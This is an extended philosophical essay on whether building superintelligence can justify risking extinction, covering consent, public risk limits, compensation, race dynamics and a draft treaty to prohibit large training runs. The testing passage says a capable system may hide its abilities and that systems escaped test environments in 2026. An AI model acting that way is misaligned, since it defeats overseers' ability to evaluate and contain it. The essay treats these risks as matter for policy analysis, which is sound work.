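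Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, objected that if the present state of the world already settles what will happen, the victim either will or won't be injured, and a 10 per cent risk only describes what we don't know. This difficulty is greater for a first superintelligence than for a driver, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the figure. According to a student essay in Lex Loci (2013), Finkelstein replies that the objection matters only if injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation. But here she assumes much of what she has to prove. A simpler answer is that people have to act on the evidence they have, so Beth can't defend herself by saying that Adam was always going to be fine.

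In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues instead that people can complain of a risk because it limits their options, whether or not it makes their lives go worse. Someone who sets a trap on a path has taken a safe path away from the people who might use it, even if they walk elsewhere and never learn about the trap. The idea fits superintelligence well, because the farmer could not avoid this danger by moving house or refusing the product, whereas most traps leave other paths open. Its weakness is that no path was perfectly safe to begin with, so Oberdiek's account needs some threshold at which added danger closes an option. A one-in-a-billion risk presumably falls below it.

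Whether danger is itself a harm matters less for preventing a launch than it first appears. The harm principle permits the use of power to prevent harm, so it applies to dangerous projects even if Rowe is right that danger is not a harm. The dispute mostly affects whether a builder whose project happens to harm no one owes anything to the people he endangered. Either view still needs an explanation of why Beth acts wrongly and a sober driver doesn't.

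### The demand for consent

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins by asking readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects readers to refuse. He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5.

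Häggström lists several differences between the driver and Altman. The driver knows the odds, but Altman did not. Altman's choice had far more to gain and far more to lose, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four. The driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked very few people, if any. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the paper's date, and no catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence that the release was safe, since a driver who jumps at those odds also lands safely 99 times out of 100.

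The taxi comparison is less convincing about the benefits, because the jump saves only five minutes. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be reasonable. But it would seem wrong for the driver to jump while the other passengers shouted at him to stop. So the comparison supports a duty to ask the passengers more strongly than it supports any particular limit on risk.

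Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". The project had already tested the bomb in July 1945 without asking the rest of the world, though the war and its secrecy made asking impossible. AI companies don't have that excuse, because they announce their plans in public.

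Several recent writers complain that companies are developing superintelligence without asking the public's permission. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity if this was acceptable. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls building without permission a form of tyranny, and compares the companies to a fertiliser maker in Toronto who announces that a new compound might kill everyone in North America. It also recalls that Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, which the company has not created. Altman explained that if he were not involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide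 what happened to him.

But these writers ask for different things. Rost cites Aguirre, among others, for the demand that humanity explicitly consent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that humanity close the "gates" to autonomous systems smarter than people and develop AI tools instead. Its website version, however, leaves open a decision to go further with strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". Dialogue is less than consent, because people can take part in it and still be ignored. Browne's commentary for RUSI asks for widespread public consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population.

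In Feinberg's sense of consent, a majority cannot consent for those who object. If three of four boxers agree to fight, the fourth may still complain when somebody hits him. A worldwide majority vote could give the builders a different justification, that the procedure was fair, but it would not show that the peoples who voted against had accepted the risk. Häggström seems to recognize this. He calls for *democratic* consent because he thinks informed consent, in the medical sense, doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. He wants elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters understand it. An American election of that kind would improve on the present situation, but a farmer in Senegal would have no vote in it.

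### How a 10 per cent risk compares with public limits

If nobody can get everyone's consent, a government might instead set a maximum risk, as it does for chemical plants. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the British Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers in dangerous jobs. For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below these limits, the operator must still reduce the risk wherever reasonably practicable, and the regulator treats it as broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million a year.

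A 10 per cent risk of killing everybody is not an extreme guess. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent, though *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as including misuse by people and states. A 10 per cent risk would be a thousand times the British limit on annual risk to the public if it fell within one year, and about a hundred times the limit if it were spread evenly over ten.

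The result depends heavily on the estimate, so people who accept the limit can still disagree about whether the project breaks it. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit, though that estimate probably understates the danger of an actual launch.

The limit also covers only the danger to one person, not the loss of everyone at once. For single accidents that kill 50 people or more, the same regulator wants the chance at any one site to stay below 1 in 5,000 a year. Safety engineers often lower the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. For eight billion deaths, that rule would permit a chance of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no one could show that any large project was that safe. Häggström notes that even crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain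 of events that ends in a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

Häggström is wary of simply multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths, because decision theorists disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks decision-makers must take very seriously, but he won't say that it settles the matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI, which he calls their Faust parameter, and put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A Faust parameter also measures only the risk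 that one person would accept, and Aaronson's 2 per cent gives him no right to accept that risk on anyone else's behalf.

The comparison with chemical plants is weakest on the benefits. A plant doesn't cure its neighbours' diseases, so the regulator can look at the danger it adds and mostly ignore any deaths it prevents. If superintelligence saved many of the people it endangered, medicine would be a better comparison. Surgeons can perform operations that kill one patient in ten because their patients agree to the risk. The benefits therefore make a high risk easier to defend, but mainly when the people exposed to it accept it.

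Häggström thinks developers should have to show, before they deploy a system, that they have met the limit, whatever it is. He doubts that current testing could show this. Testers cannot try every situation a system will meet, a capable system may hide what it can do, and testing already exposes the testers to the system. Systems escaped from test environments in 2026, which makes the last worry hard to dismiss.

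### Why asking everyone would forbid driving

The main objection to requiring consent is that it would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, and any airliner could crash into someone's house. If each person could refuse such risks, a single refusal would ground every plane. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sees no easy way around this. Giving each person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, but anything weaker is not informed consent, because people could not opt out.

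Häggström accepts that a veto for everyone would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. A builder can therefore reply that the objection to imposing superintelligence without consent would also have ruled out much of that progress. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that every risk imposed without consent is wrong. It doesn't show that building superintelligence is permissible, because ordinary driving and flying a plane drunk both put people at risk without their consent, and only the driving is permissible. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling permissible risks from wrongful ones, and a superintelligence project could meet some much more easily than others.

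In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick considered letting people impose some risks if they pay compensation. This could cover driving, since insurance can pay accident victims afterward. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so a builder would have to pay people in advance for exposing them to the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta defend a theory of this kind, David McCarthy's, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* It holds people liable for the risks they impose on others.

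At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, someone with 40 years left would be owed roughly $1 million in compensation for a 10 per cent risk. For eight billion people, the total is about 70 times what the world produces in a year. Jones's figure comes from Americans facing small risks, so it is probably too high for poorer countries, but it is too low for people who would not accept a 10 per cent risk at any price. The builder could offer shares in the project instead of cash, but they would be worth something only if the project succeeded. Nozick also worried that a rule of "impose now and pay later" lets the imposer set terms that the other side might have refused. Drivers cannot bargain with pedestrians in advance, but builders could bargain with some 200 governments and with peoples who lack a state, so they have much less reason to skip it.

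Hansson's own solution, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), is a fair exchange of risks. He holds that everyone has a provisional right not to be put at risk by others, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads. *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (Hurd, 2003) examines George Fletcher's related theory that people owe compensation for harm from dangers that their victims don't impose in return. Two pilots who share the sky endanger each other about equally, but a family in a house below poses no comparable danger to either of them.

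A superintelligence project looks more like the plane and the house, because the farmer in Senegal imposes no comparable danger on California. Senegal has no nuclear weapons and emits very little greenhouse gas, which undercuts the reply a builder might make that states already put each other at risk in these ways. To satisfy Hansson, the project would have to give the endangered peoples a reliable share of the benefits and make the whole arrangement better for each of them than going without. A treaty could perhaps secure the share, but it is harder to make the arrangement better for everyone, because someone who has a long life ahead, or who doesn't want the new world at all, may end up worse off.

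T. M. Scanlon asks whether people could justify a practice to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so small gains to millions of people cannot outweigh one person's death. Scanlon originally held that a person's complaint about a possible injury is no weaker because the injury is unlikely. But he still allowed driving and flying if people took reasonable care, because forbidding everything dangerous would burden everyone's life too much.

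Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should judge a risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine gives every child better prospects, even though about a thousand children would die and have a much more serious complaint than those left with a paralysed leg by the first. Frick thinks we may choose the second because we could justify it to each child in terms of that child's own chances.

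The builders can make their best case under Frick's test. If the new medicine lengthened lives enough and reached everybody, building could improve most people's prospects even at a substantial risk. But it has to improve the prospects of each person, including the young, and the builders would still owe a justification to anyone whose prospects it did not improve. With a 10 per cent risk of death, a girl who can expect 70 more years gains only if success would give her at least 78. The test also has to count what she cares about besides the length of her own life.

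A catastrophe would kill everyone, so judging the decision by its outcome doesn't allow the usual comparison between a few victims and many winners. The comparison would instead be between the people killed and the people who, in a world without superintelligence, would have died of curable diseases. Both groups' complaints are about death, so comparing them is unlikely to settle much. Scanlon's requirement of reasonable care is more useful. A builder who launches now, when another year of work would make the system considerably safer, has not taken reasonable care unless the delay itself would do great harm. That rules out launching merely to beat a competitor to market.

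Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that imposing a risk can be wrong because it involves domination. This helps explain why someone can object to a danger that never hurts him. A driver is subject to speed limits, courts and voters, so he can't endanger pedestrians as he pleases. A laboratory that alone decides how much risk eight billion people will face has unchecked power over them, even if it chooses carefully.

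A project could meet this objection before the launch by accepting outside control. The peoples at risk would need a real share in the body that licenses the project, access to the evidence and the power to stop it. Letting outsiders inspect the work would not be enough if the company kept the final decision for itself. The objection may return after the launch because, as Rost points out, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that governed people would dominate them if they had no effective way to contest what it did. An alternative is to build a system that never governs and stays under shared control, though perhaps no one knows how to do this.

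### If others will build it anyway

Builders rarely claim to have everyone's consent. More often, they say that the danger will come whether or not they take part. Häggström lists this among the motives of the leading companies and quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". He also insists that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. A burglar, for example, is still to blame even if somebody else would have robbed the unlocked house.

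Still, if a worse builder is certain to succeed, a careful one who stays out protects nobody. Suppose a rival's system would carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careful company's 10 per cent. If the careful company replaces the rival, it lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points, and the farmer might welcome that. If both companies build and either system could cause the catastrophe, the risk rises to 23.5 per cent, assuming the dangers are independent. This defence of building therefore depends on whether a new builder replaces the others or joins them.

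The history Häggström recounts suggests that new companies join the competition to build superintelligence rather than replace the companies already in it. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each group had reasons to think it would do better than its predecessors, and the result was four competitors instead of one. A more careful company may have improved how the others behaved, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it replaced them.

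A race can also make the prediction true. If two states each expect the other to build superintelligence at the same 10 per cent risk, each expects to face that danger whatever it does. Each therefore compares only the results of winning and losing, and decides to race, although both would prefer that neither built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that draw competitors into such a race "the suicide region". Häggström thinks Americans who invoke China tend to overlook that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than they are to destroy the world. That is probably true, but the race requires only that each side expect the other to continue.

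The value of winning also depends on how the winner uses the lead. Bostrom describes a front-runner that spends its lead on extra precautions. This pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, three months of extra work lowers it only to about 9.7 per cent. The gain could be larger if, as he expects, safety work speeds up once the finished system exists. But a builder that cites its own caution as the justification for building should say how long it would wait and what would happen if a rival launched in the meantime.

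To override a refusal on the ground that a rival would build superintelligence anyway, a builder would have to show that the rival would succeed at about the same time, that its own system would be considerably safer, and that its project would prevent or disarm the rival's. It would also have to show that it had sought an agreement under which everyone stopped, and would have kept to it. A government that rejects such an agreement can hardly claim that other governments leave it no choice. If all the builders rely on this argument, together they cause the situation that each calls unavoidable.

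### If the benefits will reach the objectors

Another defence is that the people at risk will also gain, whereas an ordinary polluter's neighbours get only the smoke. That difference is important, but giving people a benefit doesn't usually give the giver a right to endanger them. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops cubes of gold from a plane over an island because he has no other way to share his wealth. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of an islander, who keeps gold worth millions. The islander may be glad on balance, but he still seems to have a complaint against the man for doing this without asking.

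Shiffrin thinks that it is much easier to justify harming someone without consent to save them from a greater harm than to give them a pure benefit. For example, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car. Builders who promise medicine therefore have a stronger case under her distinction than those who promise wealth. But the rescuer's justification depends on the man being unable to answer, whereas most peoples can answer and some will have refused.

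The promised benefits must also reach the people put at risk. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves the distribution of benefits out of his analysis because he is studying when to build. For a people who object, that distribution is central to whether the risk could ever be worth it. A builder would therefore need commitments that somebody else could enforce after the launch, when the builder might be far more powerful than any court. It would also have to show that the gains to the people who bore the danger were large enough, and that those people regarded them as gains. The farmer, for example, may want malaria to disappear but not want to live for a thousand years among machines that run everything.

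### If delay also kills

The last defence of building superintelligence is that refusing to build it is also dangerous, because people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom adds that other threats to civilisation may grow as technology advances. Truthdig's comparison with a fertiliser company is therefore a poor one, because nobody on the street in Toronto is dying for lack of fertiliser.

A closer comparison would be a company with a cure for ageing that spreads only through the air. Releasing it would have a 90 per cent chance of making everyone young and healthy and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Many dying people would want the company to release it. I suspect most of us would still think the company should not do so on its own authority, even though people die each day while it asks the rest of us. Those deaths give the company a strong reason to ask quickly and honestly, and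 perhaps to demand a decision soon.

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also suggests that consent is needed, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. One person's agreement is enough for surgery because the operation endangers only the patient. A dying man who agrees to the building of superintelligence accepts only his own share of the risk, so the objections of others who would be put at risk still need an answer.

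Nor can builders assume they know what the old and the sick want. Bostrom cites a study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month out of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people chosen to decide for them systematically underestimated how unwilling they were to trade away time, and a company on another continent is likely to do worse. Bostrom takes the study as evidence that very old people value further life, which strengthens the complaint against delay. But the patients also cared a great deal about the time they already had, and it isn't clear that they would stake it on a gamble.

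To justify overriding a refusal, a builder who relies on this defence would have to show that superintelligence would save many people who would otherwise die, and that no safer system could save most of them. Narrow medical AI that designs drugs might provide part of the benefit, and Aguirre's case for AI tools depends on this. The builder would also have to show that waiting would do little to reduce the danger. The defence is strong if safety research has stalled and the other threats to civilisation are growing. If another year would reduce the risk by a percentage point or more, the deaths during that year would not justify skipping the research, though they would be a reason to fund it generously.

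## Testing a decision to prohibit against the claims of those denied the benefits

Peoples who refuse the risk of superintelligence are safe only if nobody builds it anywhere, so protecting them means stopping the peoples who want it. How much those peoples would lose depends on what the prohibition covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one of the most detailed proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American research group that Yudkowsky and Soares lead.

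### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model performs better. They measure training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, a million billion billion steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. People may keep using existing models, but may not spend more than 10^23 FLOP on training them further. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the 10^24 limit by mid-2025.

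To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

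The draft also restricts work on faster AI chips and research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Where it prohibits research outright, it also bans funding, publishing and teaching that research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think that a limit on training would soon fail without them. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week.

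Much of today's AI would remain legal. People could run existing chatbots and develop AI for particular purposes, such as discovering drugs, diagnosing illness or modelling the climate. A technical body could also let a medical or self-driving project exceed the training limits.

An Executive Council sits above the technical body, and its only members at the start are the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto the technical body's actions. Every training run between the two limits needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. A hospital in Lagos that wanted to train a medium-sized model on its own records would normally need the consent of both inspectors.

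Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could misuse the monitoring to control their own citizens. They think the plan is worth these losses and risks because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous, and would probably leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth.

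### What the harm principle permits

Supporters of a prohibition have a straightforward defence under the harm principle, because they want to stop conduct that might kill other people. They don't claim to know what is good for the peoples who want superintelligence, as a government does when it bans a drug for the user's own sake. If a man has no right to fill his cellar with fireworks, he can't complain that his neighbours have limited his freedom by removing them.

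This defence shows only that a prohibition may be considered, not that it is justified. Mill warned in *On Liberty* that although only harm to others can justify interference, it doesn't always do so. Somebody still has to compare the harm a prohibition would prevent with the losses it would cause.

A prohibition on superintelligence also has to cover much conduct that is harmless in itself. Nobody expects a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to kill everyone, but the draft forbids it because nobody knows at what point training becomes dangerous. Mill discussed a similar problem with poisons. He thought society could ban their manufacture if people bought them only to commit murder, but because poisons also have innocent uses, he preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name and purpose. The draft's middle band, in which developers report their plans before training,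 resembles Mill's register, though an inspector can also refuse permission. The outright ban above 10^24 FLOP is harder to defend on his reasoning, because a large model might discover drugs as well as endanger people. The best defence is that a register helps the police find a poisoner after a murder, which would be no use after extinction.

### Whether denying a benefit is a harm

Suppose a woman in Malawi has a disease that no doctor can treat, and superintelligence would have produced a cure in time. Governments prohibit superintelligence, and she dies. Whether they harmed her depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare her death with.

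If the baseline is today's world, those who imposed the prohibition did not harm her, because she was already ill and the prohibition made her no worse off. A builder who causes a catastrophe, by contrast, makes everybody worse off than they are today. This baseline therefore gives supporters of a prohibition the asymmetry they want, but it gives the wrong answer in simpler cases. If customs officers burn a parcel of medicine on its way to her, they surely harm her, even though she never had the medicine.

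If the baseline is the world with superintelligence, the prohibition harmed her because she would have lived had it not been imposed. That fits the parcel case, but we know the parcel contained medicine, while superintelligence might have killed her. If that risk was 10 per cent, she lost at most a 90 per cent chance of a cure. This baseline also counts too much as harm. It implies that a regulator who closes a reckless drug trial harms every patient the drug might eventually have cured, though few people think the regulator wrongs them.

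A third baseline is what she was owed, which fits Feinberg's view that a harm must also be a wrong. The medicine in the parcel was hers, so the officers wronged her by burning it. The patients had no claim to a drug that its makers could test only by endangering others. This seems the best of the three baselines, but it can't settle the dispute alone, because we first need to know what the woman in Malawi is entitled to.

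We should judge a decision to build superintelligence and a decision to prohibit it against the same baseline. Supporters of a prohibition are tempted to compare building with today's world, while builders are tempted to compare a ban with a world in which superintelligence has already turned out well. Supporters of a prohibition may also treat the deaths that continue under a ban as if no one were responsible for them. Bostrom objects to using today's world as the baseline because it is not a safe state that people can choose to stay in.

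### What the denied can claim

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last decades. About 62 million people die each year, so more than 1.2 billion would die during a 20-year halt. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If superintelligence could have prevented every ordinary death from its first day, a prohibition that removed the whole risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented after about 13 years. If superintelligence could have prevented half of those deaths, this would take about 26 years.

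These figures overstate the case for building, because no medicine reaches everyone on its first day and because the figures leave out everyone who would never be born after an extinction. Still, they show a gap in the case for the draft. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should make governments act. That chance may well justify a halt, but there is a limit to how long a halt it can justify, at least to people who care mainly about those now alive.

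People denied the benefits can also appeal to human rights law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. A ban on publishing and teaching certain kinds of computer science restricts that freedom. China is a party to the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

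It is less clear that the article entitles anyone to superintelligence. A right to share in scientific progress most naturally covers what scientists have already discovered, such as existing vaccines, and does not require other people to let a particular invention be made. Article 4 of the covenant also lets states limit its rights by law to promote the general welfare. The UN committee that monitors the covenant accepted in *General Comment 25* (2020) that states may act against grave or irreversible harm before the science is certain. So the right to science gives people denied superintelligence a strong claim to the AI that remains legal, and a claim to hear reasons for every restriction, but not a veto over a prohibition.

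The Declaration on the Right to Development, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986, fits their complaint more closely. It names peoples as well as individuals as holders of the right, and it includes a call for states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. A poor country could argue that a worldwide ban on the most productive technology ever conceived is such an obstacle. The declaration isn't binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. It also entitles every people to development, including those whose development would end if an attempt to build superintelligence went wrong.

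Poorer countries can also complain that rich states would freeze their own lead. Under the draft, a country that trained a large model before the agreement could keep using it, while a country that had none could never train one. Washington and Beijing would have to approve transfers of the machines that make AI chips, and could also limit how many chips the world produces. The American colonists could have made much the same complaint about Britain, whose Iron Act barred them from building new steel furnaces.

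Scher and colleagues could reply that the leaders in AI give up more than anyone else, since they were about to move ahead. Many existing models are also free to download, and the draft presumes that member states may buy chips from one another. These points answer the charge that the agreement would widen the gap. But the gap would remain, and a country with few hospitals has more reason than a rich one to object to staying where it is.

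Some supporters of a ban reply that the poor would have received the benefits late or not at all. In *The Reversal Test*, a paper about enhancing human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord (2006) ask whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read in the centuries when only elites could. Almost nobody would say so, and unequal access is likewise a poor reason to deny superintelligence to everyone. It is a better reason for those left out to refuse to share the danger, because superintelligence could kill them, whereas other people's reading didn't endanger the lives of the illiterate.

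### Those who doubt the danger

Many of those denied the benefits think there is little danger to weigh against them. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed warnings of extinction as nonsense. In 2024 he compared demands to control superintelligence now to demands in 1925 to control airliners flying near the speed of sound, which nobody could have made safe before they were designed. He does not expect today's language models to reach human-level intelligence, and he thinks engineers can build limits into whatever replaces them.

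If LeCun is right that language models won't lead to superintelligence, the training limit would prevent no catastrophe, but it wouldn't delay any cures from superintelligence either. People would lose only ordinary improvements in AI. A critic who says superintelligence is far away can't also count its cures among the losses from prohibiting it this decade, though someone who expects it soon and thinks it will be safe can. LeCun would still have a grievance, because regulators could extend the research restrictions to any alternative approach that looked likely to succeed, including his.

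The comparison with airliners is a good argument against detailed safety rules for a machine nobody has designed, but a weaker one against a halt. Early aircraft killed their crews and some people on the ground, and engineers learned from the crashes. If the first superintelligence could kill everyone, engineers might have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

Each side usually tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Liberals traditionally place it on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and safety regulators place it on whoever creates a danger. Applied strictly, either rule decides the matter in advance. Supporters of a prohibition might be unable to prove conclusively that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe until one happened. If builders instead had to prove that it would not cause one, the same rule would let anyone block any new technology by imagining a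 disaster that its builders could not rule out.

It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof. Those who want a prohibition should show that the danger is credible to many informed people, including some who have no interest in exaggerating it. Builders should then have to show that they can control it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Scher and colleagues report, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most gave a lower chance. Still, no aviation authority would certify an aircraft if 38 per cent of engineers thought it had at least a one in ten chance of crashing. Those who want a prohibition seem to have met their part of the burden, though LeCun's dissent is a reason to keep checking.

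The draft avoids part of this argument by defining superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. LeCun could agree to ban that without conceding that anyone is close to building it. But the draft also presumes that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and he would dispute that.

### Whether endangering people is worse than withholding a benefit

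Most people feel that exposing someone to death is worse than failing to provide a cure. This feeling may partly reflect a bias towards the status quo. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Among customers with the more reliable supply, about 60 per cent preferred to keep it and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent preferred to keep theirs and about 6 per cent chose the other group's option. It is unlikely that most customers in both groups just happened to have the service that suited them best.

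Bostrom and Ord propose a test for such cases, which is to ask people who think that increasing something would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Anyone who answers no should explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone who opposes much longer lives should say whether shorter lives would be an improvement. The test doesn't prove that the present amount is wrong, but most quantities could be improved by raising or lowering them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the one in question could not.

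The test works well against people who oppose superintelligence because they distrust longer lives or greater abundance. It is much weaker against those who want the cures but fear building superintelligence to get them. They can explain why they would make AI neither weaker nor far stronger, because weakening today's AI would lose benefits without removing much danger, while making it far stronger might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues don't defend exactly the present level, since they set their limit for new models below what developers had already reached. Bostrom and Ord admit that danger can be a good reason for leaving things alone if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They also say that their test is less decisive for very large changes, and superintelligence would be among the largest.

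For their second test, Bostrom and Ord imagine a new plague that cuts everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 20, and a superintelligence that could restore the lost 20. People build it for this purpose and survive. Later the plague disappears, and they can now expect 60 years. Hardly anyone would dismantle the system to get back to 40. If people would build the system during the plague and keep it afterwards, Bostrom and Ord would take this as a strong but not conclusive reason to think that building it would have been good even without the plague.

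The inference fails if the risk is high enough. During the plague, people stake 20 years for a chance of 40, which adds to their expected years if the risk is below 50 per cent. Without the plague, they stake 40 years for a chance of 60, which adds to their expected years only if the risk is below 33 per cent. At a risk of 40 per cent, somebody could consistently build the system during the plague, keep it afterwards, and refuse to build it in a healthy world. At 10 per cent, expected years favour building in both cases, so anyone who refuses in a healthy world needs some other reason, such as the survival of a people or the wrong of endangering others without their consent. Bostrom and Ord expressly exclude the second kind of reason from their tests.

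Governments that ban superintelligence also do more than withhold its benefits, because they stop others from providing them. Stopping a rescue normally requires a very good reason, such as a serious danger to other people. But we already let people impose small risks on strangers in order to save lives. An ambulance may go through a red light, though it may not drive along a crowded pavement. So the moral difference between endangering people and withholding help from them is real but limited. If building superintelligence carried a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a ban would probably be the greater wrong. At one in ten, building it would be much closer to the kind of risk we forbid even when it could save lives.

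A people might vote, after a long and honest debate, to accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the danger stopped at its borders, the harm principle would forbid outsiders to interfere. But the danger crosses borders, so this people can't accept it without imposing it on others, who may therefore refuse. The willing people then loses, through no fault of its own, a choice that would have been entirely its own with almost any other technology.

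A people willing to accept the risks of superintelligence but forbidden to build it is in much the same position as a healthy traveller quarantined because he might be infectious. Doctors may confine him for other people's safety, but most of us think he is owed food, lost wages and a prompt test that could release him. The peoples protected by the ban similarly owe the willing people help with ordinary medicine, a share of the AI that remains legal, and a serious effort to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join by offering them security and access to computing. They expect the world to work on safety during the halt, but none of the fifteen articles in their draft agreement commits anybody to pay for that work or for medicine.

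### Conditions for a defensible prohibition

Because a prohibition stops people from attempting rescues, its supporters must show that it is necessary. A milder rule would be better if it reduced the danger nearly as much. Scher and colleagues consider several alternatives. They reject licensing because no regulator knows how to make superintelligence safe either. They doubt that defences against new weapons would arrive in time, and they call relying on AI systems to solve the safety problem an irresponsible gamble. These are good reasons for a halt if the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent, but weaker reasons for a halt of decades, since Scher and colleagues allow that five years might reduce the risk substantially.

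What is necessary can also change. In 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models. They warned that more capable models would also require controls on everyday use. A government considering the draft now would have to repeat that assessment and might find that the same protection requires a more intrusive agreement.

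The *scope* should be narrow, because a restriction that doesn't reduce the danger deprives people of benefits for no reason. The draft does fairly well on this, since it leaves existing services running, protects research on particular applications, and exempts small computers. But Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and the line between general research and medical research could be hard to draw when the best tool for finding drugs is a general model. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also widen the restrictions immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Council's approval. A fairer draft would require officials to explain each refusal and let the hospital in Lagos appeal to someone other than the two governments that refused it.

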